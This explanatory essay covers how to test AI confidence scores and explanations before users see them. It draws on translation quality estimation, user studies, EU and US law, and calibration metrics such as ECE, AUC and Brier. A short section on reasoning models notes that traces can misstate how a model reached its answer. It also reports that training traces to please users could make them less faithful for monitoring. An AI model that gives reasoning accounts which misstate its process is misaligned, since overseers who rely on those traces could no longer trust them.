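# Testing Model Explanations and Confidence Estimates Before Showing Them to Users

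## What explanations and confidence estimates are, and what it means to test them

Many AI products show a *signal* alongside the model's output to help people judge it, such as a percentage, a coloured label, underlined words or a paragraph of reasons. Some signals are confidence estimates, which are meant to indicate how likely the output is to be right, or how good it is. Others are explanations, which are meant to show how the model arrived at the output or what is wrong with it. Testing a signal means finding out whether it helps people judge the output, preferably before they start to depend on it.

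Machine translation is a good first example because users often cannot read the output. Each year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a contest between systems that assess translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian"), which a machine translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" The assessing system gives this translation a score of 25% and marks the faulty words. Commercial tools display similar assessments. Trados' *Learn about machine translation quality estimation (MTQE)* describes green, yellow and red labels on each segment of text. DeepL's *One model to translate, one model to evaluate* presents a tool that lists possible errors in a column beside the translation and grades them critical, major or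 minor.

Before shipping such a screen, a team needs to know what the 25% means. It is a score on a quality scale, but a customer may well read it as a one-in-four chance that the translation is right. WMT's guidance to its human annotators, whose ratings the automatic systems try to predict, puts "broken" at 0%, "flawed" at 33%, "good" at 66% and "perfect" at 100%. WMT (2026) has since added a contest on the simpler question of whether a translation is free of errors. A segment passes only if annotators gave it at least 85 and marked no errors in it. The organisers warn against applying that threshold to other scores without checking it, so a team that wants to show green above 85 would first need to check that the threshold suits its own scores.

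The team also needs to know whether the highlights fall on real errors. In the 2025 contest, the best highlighter by average score, a Google model called GemSpanEval, reached an F1 of 13.5%. F1 combines precision (how much of the highlighted text a human annotator had also marked) with recall (how much of the human's marking the system found). A second human, scored in the same way on slightly fewer languages, reached 47.5%. The human score is also low because there is no single correct set of highlights to test against. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) found similarly low agreement on other data. Even when an overlap of one character counted as a match, agreement between humans reached an F1 of at most 51%, and four language models scored between 39% and 44% against the humans. None of the four was among the strongest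 models of 2026, so the gap between models and humans may have narrowed since.

The team also needs to know whether the customer will then send the sentence, reword it, or pay a translator. Highlighting a Spanish word is of little use to a customer who knows no Spanish.

### How the signals are made

Building a confidence score takes the least extra computation when it uses the probabilities that a language model already computes. At each step in generating text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) gave a small classifier the log-probabilities of each translated word and its two neighbours, the sentence's average log-probability and the word's length. They used the classifier's output to colour suspect words red. On their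 best English–Czech system, the classifier labelled 77% of words correctly, but its F1 on the bad words was only 0.14. Most words in a decent translation are correct, so a classifier can label most words correctly and still find few of the errors. The researchers suspected that probabilities carry too little information about the worst errors, such as a wrong number or name.

A team can get a confidence estimate by asking the model how sure it is. The model generates "90% sure" the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that the answers it labels 90% sure are right nine times in ten. A team can also measure how often repeated samples agree. For example, the system might ask the model for the year of an event ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If eight runs give the same year, that year gets a score of 0.8. This method takes ten runs instead of one,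 and a mistake that the model makes every time gets a perfect score.

Quality estimation, a term from machine translation, means predicting how good an output is without a correct answer to compare it with. A separate, trained model usually does this. DeepL, for example, keeps its evaluating model apart from its translating model, on the grounds that language models favour their own output when they check it. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, describe two estimators made by fine-tuning Google's open model Gemma 3 on translations that people had assessed for earlier WMT contests. MetricX-25 outputs a number. GemSpanEval writes out the erroneous stretches of text with their severity and category, and includes some of the surrounding words so that each highlight lands in the right place. When Almaghout and colleagues had language models give the positions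 of errors, at least 80% of the positions did not match the words that the same model had quoted as wrong. Highlights based on those positions would have marked the wrong words, even if the model had judged the translation well.

Feature attribution traces a prediction back to the parts of the input that contributed to it. Some methods compute how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in each input, while others remove or alter words and measure the effect. Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021), in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*, proposed using attribution to highlight translation errors, reasoning that the words that explain a low quality score should be the mistranslated ones. In one of their examples, a Romanian sentence about Serbian troops pursuing the retreating Austrians was translated as "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on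 20 August in withdrawal". All three annotators marked "withdrawal" and two of them marked "Austria". One team's system, built without word-level labels, gave its highest scores to the same two words.

A written explanation gives the reasons in prose. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), the language model Llama 3 wrote comments averaging 46 words on the quality of Spanish translations. Reasoning models also produce a reasoning trace, the text generated before the answer. Products show the trace in full or, often, as a summary. The trace can misrepresent the process that produced the answer, and summarising it can introduce further errors. Citations attach a source to a claim. Some systems retrieve documents and generate the answer from them, while others generate the answer first and then look for support. With either method, the cited page can be real and on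 topic without supporting the claim.

Some signals give the user material to compare instead of a verdict. In translation, the obvious example is back-translation, in which a machine translates the foreign text back into the user's own language. Ki and colleagues also built a table of questions about the original text, with answers drawn from the original in one column and from the back-translation in the other, and a difference in colour marks any mismatch. In *Outbound Translation User Interface Ptakopět*, Zouhar and Bojar (2019) point out a known weakness of back-translation. The second translation can repair an error made in the first, so the user sees a sound sentence and no sign of the error.

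### Three pairs of terms

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what actually led the model to its output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader. If a man turns down a dinner because he dislikes the host but says he has to work late, his explanation is plausible but not faithful. If he stays home because of a bad horoscope and says so, his explanation is faithful, but the host might not believe it. Fomicheva and colleagues measured plausibility by comparing each system's highlights with the words that people had marked. The match on "Austria" and "withdrawal" is good evidence of plausibility, but only a test that interferes with the input or the model can show whether those words lowered the score. The comments in the study by Ki and colleagues should be judged on whether they are true, not on whether they are faithful to the translator, because Llama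 3 was commenting on translations in which the researchers had planted errors.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of correct outputs. *Discrimination* is how well a score separates correct outputs from incorrect ones. Suppose it rains on three days in ten. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day. Another forecaster announces 90% before every wet day and 80% before every dry one. This forecaster is badly calibrated, because it never rains on the 80% days, but discriminates perfectly, so a listener who notices the pattern can tell which days will be wet. A product needs calibration if it shows people a percentage to take at face value. If it only uses the score to choose which outputs go to a human reviewer, discrimination is enough, provided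 that someone sets the cut-off using real data. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system still answers itself, without abstaining or passing them on.

The remaining terms describe the user's behaviour. *Over-reliance* is accepting an output that is wrong, as when a driver follows the satnav down a road that ends at a river. *Under-reliance* is rejecting an output that is right, as when the driver ignores a correct detour and sits in traffic. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones. Zouhar and Bojar saw over-reliance in a small study in which eight Czech speakers with at most beginner's German composed messages in German. They had back-translation throughout and highlights for some of the tasks, and could reword a message until satisfied or give up on it. A fluent speaker later gave the worst possible rating to 24% of the translations they accepted.

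However, users can rely on the signal as well as the output. Ki and colleagues define over-reliance as changing a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the signal. Missing highlights can cause this as easily as misplaced ones. When the estimator in their study flagged nothing, participants were told that the AI had not detected any errors. The same estimator, xCOMET-XXL, had an average recall of about 13% in the 2025 WMT contest, on texts that the organisers had chosen to be difficult. On such texts, the absence of highlights is weak evidence that a translation has no errors.

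### Three levels of evaluation

The current debate about testing signals starts from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* by Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017). They complained that researchers relied largely on "you'll know it when you see it" to judge whether a model was interpretable, meaning whether people could understand its workings. They proposed three levels of evaluation instead.

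Application-grounded evaluation tests a system with real users doing the real task. If the system is meant to help doctors with diagnosis, the test measures how well doctors diagnose patients when they use it. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by a human would have helped. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task, so that laypeople can take part at lower cost. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or work out what change to the input would change the output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants and instead measures a formal property as a proxy for the quality of the explanation, such as how few features a model uses.

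The scheme was meant for explanations, but it also fits confidence scores fairly well, and the translation studies fall at different levels of it. The WMT contests are *offline tests*: they compare a signal with labelled data, and no user makes a decision. The study by Ki and colleagues is a *user study*, in which people decide with and without the signal, though the task was simplified and the Spanish-speaking neighbour who was to receive the translation was fictional. *QE4PE* (2025) comes closer to the real task. Its participants were professional translators who corrected machine translations with highlights on them, though they worked in a purpose-built editor that most of them found short of features.

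Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that the right level of testing depends on the circumstances. They considered testing without people most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the property it measures, though it may also serve when a method is immature or an experiment with people would be unethical. They also argued that the evaluation should match the claim, so a claim that a method helps in a particular application should be tested in that application or a close substitute. One open problem they listed is which formal properties are good stand-ins for which real tasks, and much of the later disagreement is about this question.

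### The advice and the four views

This reasoning suggests that product teams should test a signal quantitatively before release, choose the measures based on what the user is trying to do, and not show signals that nobody has tested. The last recommendation may be harder to follow than it seems, because many teams never decide to add a signal. TAUS's *Quality Estimation is not solved. It's just… included*, an opinion piece from a vendor in the field, observes that quality scores now come bundled with translation software and that people stop questioning what comes bundled. Teams can also show a signal only in some cases. Zouhar and Bojar switched their highlights off outside the one subject area where the estimator worked well. According to Slator's *Does Word-Level Quality Estimation Really Improve AI Translation Post-Editing*, the translation company Unbabel shows its error flags on harder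 material only when the estimating model has high confidence in them.

Four views are relevant to this advice. The first is to show the signals, because even an imperfect warning gives people a reason to look again. The second is to withhold them. Zouhar and colleagues came close to this view when they concluded that word-level estimators might not yet be mature enough for products. The third is to test the signal offline and decide based on its measured calibration, discrimination or faithfulness. The fourth is to test it with users, because its value depends entirely on the decisions people make with it. These views disagree about whether good offline scores predict better decisions, whether an untested signal is worse than none, which measure suits which user, and how much evidence a team should have before release.

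## The case for showing the signals and the case for withholding them

People who favour showing signals often start with the person affected by a decision. A bank that refuses someone a loan owes that person a reason, even if a model did the assessing. Reasons also have a practical use. The Austrian Sozialministerium points out in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses, that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

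They also argue that users cannot judge fluent output unaided, and there is good evidence for this. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or medication. Some of the answers were badly wrong. In one, the chatbot multiplied mass by force to get an acceleration, and in another it gave a maximum daily dose of a blood-pressure drug that was about three times too high. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), participants rated the wrong answers 3.63 on average and the right ones 3.78.

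Finally, they argue that products improve through use. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of a design guidebook, recommends letting users teach a system the prediction they had expected. It also argues that although a warning may make a user trust one prediction less, a user who never over-trusted the product is less likely to feel let down by it over time. The argument about improvement through use is weaker for products whose users can't easily discover errors. Someone who photographs a plant can often find out later what it was, but someone who sends a translated message in a language they cannot read may never learn that it was wrong, so the product team gets no correction from them.

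### What the law requires

The law sometimes requires companies to give reasons. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of the agency's automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would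 reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

The words "actually applied" come close to requiring that explanations be faithful, so a plausible story about how credit scoring usually works would not be enough. The Court did not say how to check an explanation, but the kind it suggested is fairly easy to check. If an agency tells an applicant that another €300 of monthly income would have changed the outcome, the agency can run the model with the higher income and see whether the outcome changes.

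Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements (activeMind.legal, *Article 86*). Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions that a human takes with the system's help. The article does not explicitly require explanations to be accurate, though a court might well hold that a false explanation is not a meaningful one. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it covers only high-risk systems and the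 GDPR already provides an equivalent right.

Article 13 of the Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that state the level of accuracy found in testing. Article 14 requires a design that allows a human overseer to interpret the output correctly, override it and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Neither article sets a standard for how faithful the explanation of an individual output must be. A provider could meet the requirements for instructions and still ship highlights that nobody had compared with the model's behaviour, though it would then find it hard to argue that overseers could interpret the output correctly.

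Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain both articles. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives recruitment and creditworthiness assessment as examples of the Annex III uses, and medical devices, toys and lifts as examples of the products. A system already on the market before its date generally stays outside the high-risk rules until someone significantly changes its design. The dates are fixed, and the Legal 500 article advises companies not to plan on another extension. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) describes the amendments as targeted and notes that they leave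 the Act's core obligations unchanged.

The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places it in Chapter IX, among the remedies, so the postponement does not cover it. As worded, it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk is in the part the EU postponed. A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk systems to explain before December 2027, and the amended Act does not settle whether that argument is valid.

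US credit law is older and more explicit about accuracy. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants they can ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied this to complex models. It warned that explanations computed after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must still be able to validate the approximation. The circular was guidance, and the regulation doesn't contain this validation requirement.

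Even here, a lender has a good deal of choice in how to explain a refusal accurately. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary also allows more than one method of choosing the principal reasons. A lender might compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who only just passed. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal, though both would list factors the lender actually scored.

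None of these rules requires a company to show a confidence score beside an output. They cover the reasons for decisions and the information that operators need. A team that wants to show ordinary chatbot users a percentage has to justify it by its effect on those users.

### What users ask for and how they respond

Users ask to see confidence estimates. Before their experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. In hour-long sessions, participants looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a medicine's side effects, with one reply marked as high confidence and the next as low. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was. One said it would help to decide "how much research I should put in myself". Most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high" because it seemed more exact.

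Participants disagreed about what the percentage meant. Some took it as the probability that the response was correct, and others as the share of the response that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between these interpretations within a single interview. If the score is calibrated, someone who reads 85% as a probability should expect about one answer in seven to be wrong, but someone who thinks the system has already checked the answer has no reason to look further. Even a score that is perfectly calibrated as a probability could therefore mislead users who interpret it differently.

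The participants found a low score on a correct answer confusing but acceptable. They considered a high score on a wrong answer much more serious, and one participant expected to give up on AI altogether after seeing this. They also wanted sources, preferably with the relevant passage quoted, because they said they would not always click through. Some had followed links to pages that did not exist.

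Eight young people are enough to show that conflicting readings exist, but too few to show how common they are. In the survey that followed, 1,000 American adults who used an AI chatbot at least monthly were not asked what they took confidence to mean, but they rated how important it would be to know when a chatbot was not confident. For health advice, 79% rated this as important, compared with 77% for legal matters, 72% for financial decisions, 59% for everyday needs such as recipes, and 42% for role-play and games. About 81% had come across inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days. Nearly everyone claimed to verify answers at least some of the time, mostly by searching online or looking at the sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods, so people seem to want the chatbot to report low confidence without being asked.

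In the experiment, each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The answer came with no indicator, a label reading high or low confidence, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing more or less confidence. Participants rated the answer's accuracy, how much help they had in evaluating it, their trust in the chatbot and their overall impression. The next screen showed whether the answer was correct, and participants then rated their trust and overall impression again.

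The type of indicator made little difference. Before the reveal, plain confidence labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages did, although some interviewees had preferred percentages. No two types differed significantly in perceived accuracy after correction for multiple comparisons. Ratings often did not differ from those of people who saw no indicator. After the reveal, the differences between indicators disappeared, and people trusted a chatbot far more if it had been right.

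The researchers assigned high and low confidence labels without regard to whether the answer was correct, so the labels carried no information about accuracy. People still gave answers labelled high confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77, compared with 3.62 for those labelled low confidence. The same participants gave correct answers an average of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. The labels therefore affected their accuracy ratings about as much as actual correctness did. Both effects are small, and neither side of the debate should make too much of them. But a team that ships an untested confidence score cannot assume that users will notice if it is uninformative.

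I think it would be a mistake, or at least go beyond the evidence, to conclude from the vanishing effects that indicators do not matter in the long run, though people who favour withholding them might also argue this.

The experimenters told participants whether the answer was right, but nobody tells users this in ordinary use. Someone who reads that a drug's daily limit is 7,400 mg can act only on a first impression.

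The design limits the conclusions in other ways. Participants rated a static picture of someone else's conversation, had no decision to make and could not click on a source. Each saw only one example, so they could not learn whether the labels were reliable. Warren and colleagues, several of whom did this work at Meta, acknowledge these limits. They also suggest that confidence indicators had weaker effects on medical answers, but the difference in perceived accuracy between high and low labels did not vary significantly by topic.

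They found that trust fell further, on average, after a high-confidence answer than after a low-confidence one, and they suggest that conservative indicators may be preferable. But lowering every score spoils the calibration, and patients can also come to harm by ignoring correct advice.

### Using the score without showing it

If people misread a score, a team can use it inside the product without showing it. Suppose a shop's support assistant drafts an answer about a refund and a separate model scores the draft. If the score is above one threshold, the customer gets the answer. If it falls between that threshold and a lower one, a member of staff takes over. Below the lower threshold, the customer gets a message that the assistant cannot help. The score only has to discriminate between good and bad drafts, so it doesn't need to be calibrated. Apple describes something similar in its Photos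 app, which shows the pictures of a given person when confidence is high and, when it is lower, prompts the user to confirm some of them before it shows more.

This approach also has drawbacks. Someone has to spend time on each case the assistant passes on, and the team has to find out how many errors remain at the coverage it chooses. If the assistant sometimes declines to answer, customers may reasonably conclude that it is sure of the answers it does give. An answer that barely passed the threshold looks the same as one that passed easily, so a customer with a lot at stake can't tell which one to double-check.

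Withholding everything would also keep back information that is useful and easy to get right. Google PAIR gives the example of a running app that suggests a route after 6 p.m. and warns that its recommendations do not include data on street lights. The team can write this warning without a confidence score because it knows what data the app uses. The runner may know which streets are dark and can use that knowledge to judge the route. An internal confidence threshold could not make up for the missing data, because the system computes the score without it.

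The best-known argument for withholding explanations comes from medicine. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that existing methods were unlikely to help a doctor decide about an individual patient. Their example was a heat map on a chest X-ray, which marks the areas that mattered most to a model's diagnosis of pneumonia. A marked area may contain both cloudy lung tissue, which would be a good reason for the diagnosis, and the edge of the heart, which might not be. The map doesn't show which of these the model responded to, so the doctor has to guess. Doctors tend to assume it was the feature they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and her co-authors called this the interpretability gap.

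They also pointed out that an explanation is an approximation with its own errors and usually has no performance guarantee. A doctor who doubts the diagnosis must then judge whether the explanation is reliable too. They proposed instead to validate the model thoroughly on patients from different hospitals and groups. Doctors already rely on this kind of evidence when they prescribe some drugs, which trials have shown to work although nobody fully understands how. They still thought explanations could help developers and auditors look for faults across many cases.

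Others reject this conclusion. Julia Amann and colleagues had argued in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020) that leaving explainability out of clinical decision support threatens core ethical values in medicine. Their case rests partly on the information doctors and patients need to make decisions together, which validation does not provide. Validation also measures average performance. A model that is right for 95% of patients can be wrong about the one being treated, and the doctor has to decide whether to overrule it. Cynthia Rudin agreed in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that explanations added afterwards are unreliable, but concluded that developers should build models that people can understand directly, such as short scoring rules.

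The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Ghassemi and her co-authors objected to the methods available in 2021, and their objection would be much weaker against a method that passed a faithfulness test and showed the doctor which feature mattered. Amann and colleagues showed why a doctor might need an explanation, but that need does not make a poor explanation useful. The drug comparison also has a weakness, because a trial tests the pill that the patient will take, whereas a hospital that validates a model without its heat map has not tested what the doctor will see. The validation should therefore include the heat map if it is part of the product.

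### What Apple, Google and Microsoft advise

Design guidance from three large technology companies falls between showing the signals and withholding them. Apple, the most cautious of the three, tells developers to check that confidence values correspond to the quality of results, for instance by reviewing results at several thresholds or comparing versions of an app. It advises developers who are not sure how confidence correlates with quality not to convey confidence at all.

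Even when a score passes that check, Apple thinks people often learn little from a raw number. In its example, a music app's listener learns more from "Because you listen to pop music" than from "97% match". For air fare forecasts, it prefers advice such as "Consider waiting for a better price". Where such wording doesn't help, it suggests ranking the results so that the order implies confidence, or using categories such as "high chance" and "low chance". It makes an exception for weather, sports statistics and polls, where people expect figures. It generally recommends withholding low-confidence results, especially if the user didn't ask for them.

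Some of this advice creates a new signal that also needs testing. "Consider waiting for a better price" sounds less technical than "70% likely to fall", but it hides the chance of being wrong and depends on a judgement about how much risk the traveller will accept. "Because you listen to pop music" is an explanation, and it would be unfaithful if the model chose the song because it was new. Apple requires teams to check the confidence values, and a careful team would also check the sentences that replace them.

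Google PAIR puts more weight on testing with users. It advises teams to set aside plenty of time to check whether showing confidence helps, and to consider leaving it out if it does not affect decisions or could mislead. It reasonably asks what a user should do differently at 85.8% and at 87%. It calls numeric displays risky because they assume users understand probability, and someone new to the field may not know whether 80% is high or low. Its alternatives include confidence categories that each make clear what the user should do, and a short list of the most likely answers. A photo app, for example, might offer New York, Tokyo or Los Angeles, prompting users to rely on their own judgement.

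The guidebook is less convincing on how to run the test. It states that users should trust a system only as far as its abilities justify, yet its sample questions measure how much they trust a recommendation and how satisfied they are with an explanation. A display that made everyone trust every output would score very well on those questions. To find out whether trust is justified, a team has to include wrong outputs and see whether people reject them.

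In its guidebook, Google PAIR also considers a partial explanation best in most cases. Such an explanation deliberately leaves out whatever is unknown, very complex or not useful to the user. That is sensible for a plant-identifying app, but a partial explanation can be entirely accurate and still omit the factor that decided the outcome. For software that governments use in criminal sentencing, Google PAIR therefore expects an explanation complete enough for a third party to replicate the result.

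Microsoft's guidance covers only how precise a displayed number should be, not whether to show confidence at all. It advises designers to match the precision on the screen to the precision of the system, after asking a machine-learning specialist what the system can achieve. If a delivery estimate is usually off by several minutes, "about 20 minutes" is better than "19 minutes 40 seconds". Too much precision inflates users' expectations, while too little leads them to underestimate a good system. The same reasoning applies to confidence scores, since a team that has tested its score on 100 examples has no basis for telling 85.8% from 87%.

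A team could follow all three sets of advice in sequence by checking the score against results, as Apple asks, then choosing a precision that the data support, and then testing whether people make better decisions with it. However, the companies had simpler products in mind. Their examples are songs, photographs, plants, running routes and prices, where each output is a single item that can be judged right or wrong, or at least suitable for the user or not. A chatbot's answer may contain twenty claims, eighteen of them true, and a single score for the whole answer is likely to cause the same confusion that Warren and colleagues heard in their interviews.

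### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show reasoning

AI companies faced the same choice when they released reasoning models, and they started with different approaches but settled on similar ones. In September 2024, OpenAI withheld the raw reasoning traces of its first such model, o1, and showed users a model-written summary instead. Anthropic showed the raw traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. With Claude 4, three months later, it began using a smaller model to summarise the longer traces, and reported that only about 5% were long enough to need it. Google also moved from raw traces to summaries for its Gemini models in May 2025.

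The companies differed in what they told people about reliability, and Anthropic was the most direct. When it first made the trace visible, it warned that it did not know for certain whether the text reflected what was happening in the model, and that models very often based decisions on factors the trace left out. OpenAI wrote in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) that a hidden trace could help its own staff monitor a model, "assuming it is faithful and legible". Google presented its summaries as a way to make Gemini easier to understand and debug, a claim that leaves open whether the summaries are faithful.

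Users who see only a summary cannot check it against the trace. Only the company, or someone it gives access to the trace, can test whether summarising introduced errors.

OpenAI hid the trace partly for competitive reasons, since rivals could train their own models on it. Another of its reasons is relevant to any signal of this kind. OpenAI wanted the model to reason freely, without training the trace to comply with its policies or please users, because such training could make the trace less useful for monitoring. An untrained trace might contain things that OpenAI did not want the public to see. Showing the trace would have given OpenAI an incentive to make it more presentable, which could have made it less faithful.

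## The case for testing the signal itself: confidence scores

A team can't know what a 90% confidence score means until it collects answers given that score and counts how many were correct. The share could be 95% or 60%, and users would see 90% either way. People who favour offline tests want this check done before a user study, because without it the team can't tell whether participants were right to ignore the score.

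Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that developers rarely publish this comparison. They read the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The documents for all nine models included results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks, but none included a calibration figure. They offer this as an illustration rather than a survey, and they note that OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report did cover calibration. Some leaderboards also report it. Scale AI lists a calibration error beside accuracy for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, and computes it from each model's stated confidence.

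A team will usually have to run its own calibration tests, and it should run them on the score that users will see. A model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its written percentages are not, and the reverse also happens.

### Four measures and one example

Suppose a support assistant has answered 100 questions and staff have found that 70 of the answers are right. The team is choosing between two confidence scores. Score A is 0.70 for every answer. Score B is 0.99 for 50 of the answers, of which 48 are right, and 0.80 for the other 50, of which 22 are right.

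Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of calibration. The team sorts the answers into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share of right answers there, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average score. ECE measures how far the displayed score is from the observed accuracy, on average. Score A has one occupied bin, where the average score and the accuracy are both 0.70, so its error is 0. Score B is off by 0.03 in one bin and by 0.36 in the other, which averages to 0.195.

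A gets a perfect score of zero on this measure, as would a forecaster who announced a 30% chance of rain every morning in a place where it rains on 30% of days. Any system can get close to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

The area under the ROC curve measures discrimination. (ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name left over from radar.) It is the chance that a right answer picked at random has a higher score than a wrong answer picked at random, with ties counting half:

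$$\text{AUC}=P(s_{\text{right}}>s_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{right}}=s_{\text{wrong}})$$

An area of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an area of 1 means the score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Score A ties on every pair, so its area is 0.50. Score B has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 1,344 of them and the two tie in 712. Each tie counts as half, so the area is (1,344 + 356) / 2,100, or about 0.81. Only the order of the scores matters, so subtracting 0.3 from every one of B's scores would not change the area.

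The Brier score is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, where the outcome $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected penalty for a score of $p$ is $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$, which is smallest at $p=q$. Statisticians call such a measure a proper scoring rule, because forecasters gain nothing by reporting a number above or below their actual estimate. Score A gets 0.210 and Score B gets about 0.208.

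Those two results are nearly identical, even though the confidence scores are very different, because the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. It splits exactly into three parts. The first is the uncertainty in the task, 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.210, which is the same for A and B. The second is a credit, subtracted from the first, for separating the answers into groups with different success rates. B's groups are right 96% and 44% of the time, each 0.26 away from the overall 0.70, so its credit is 0.26², or 0.068. The third is an added penalty for miscalibration, the average squared gap between score and success rate, which is 0.065 for B. B's credit and penalty almost cancel, and A has neither, so both results are close to 0.210.

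The last measure plots the error rate against coverage. For each threshold $t$, the product answers only when the score is at least $t$:

$$\text{coverage}(t)=\frac{\text{answers scoring at least }t}{N},\qquad \text{error}(t)=\frac{\text{wrong answers scoring at least }t}{\text{answers scoring at least }t}$$

With Score B, the assistant could answer only the top-scoring half of the questions and pass the rest to staff. Two of those 50 answers are wrong, so the error rate falls from 30% to 4%. Score A gives no way to pick a top half, and about 30% of the answers in a random half would still be wrong. Of the four measures, this one is probably the easiest to explain to a manager because it is expressed in mistakes and workload.

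Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider the ROC area less useful for deployment than measures of calibration. The example supports the opposite view, at least for a team that can still adjust its scores. Their own motivating case compares two models that are both right 90% of the time, only one of which flags its errors. The models differ in discrimination, which calibration error alone might not show.

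### What bins and small samples do to calibration error

ECE depends on where the bin edges fall. For example, a score might be 0.82 on 50 answers, all of them right, and 0.98 on another 50, of which 40 are right. With ten equal bins, the two groups fall in different bins, each with a gap of 0.18 between the average score and the share of right answers, so ECE is 0.18. With five equal bins, both groups fall in the bin from 0.8 to 1.0, where the average score and the share of right answers are both 0.90, so ECE is 0. The score is equally bad in both cases, because the answers with the higher score are wrong more often.

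Wide bins can hide errors in this way only when a score is too high for some cases in a bin and too low for others. If a score is too high everywhere, as Score B is, the errors cannot cancel and the choice of bins matters much less.

Small samples usually inflate ECE. Because it takes the absolute value of each gap, chance deviations add up instead of canceling, and even a perfectly calibrated score gets an error above zero. Suppose answers with a score of 0.70 are right 70% of the time. The observed rate will differ from 0.70 by about 0.11 on average in a bin of ten answers, and by about 0.04 in a bin of 100. Using more, narrower bins can reveal errors that wide bins average out, but it also adds noise because each bin holds fewer answers.

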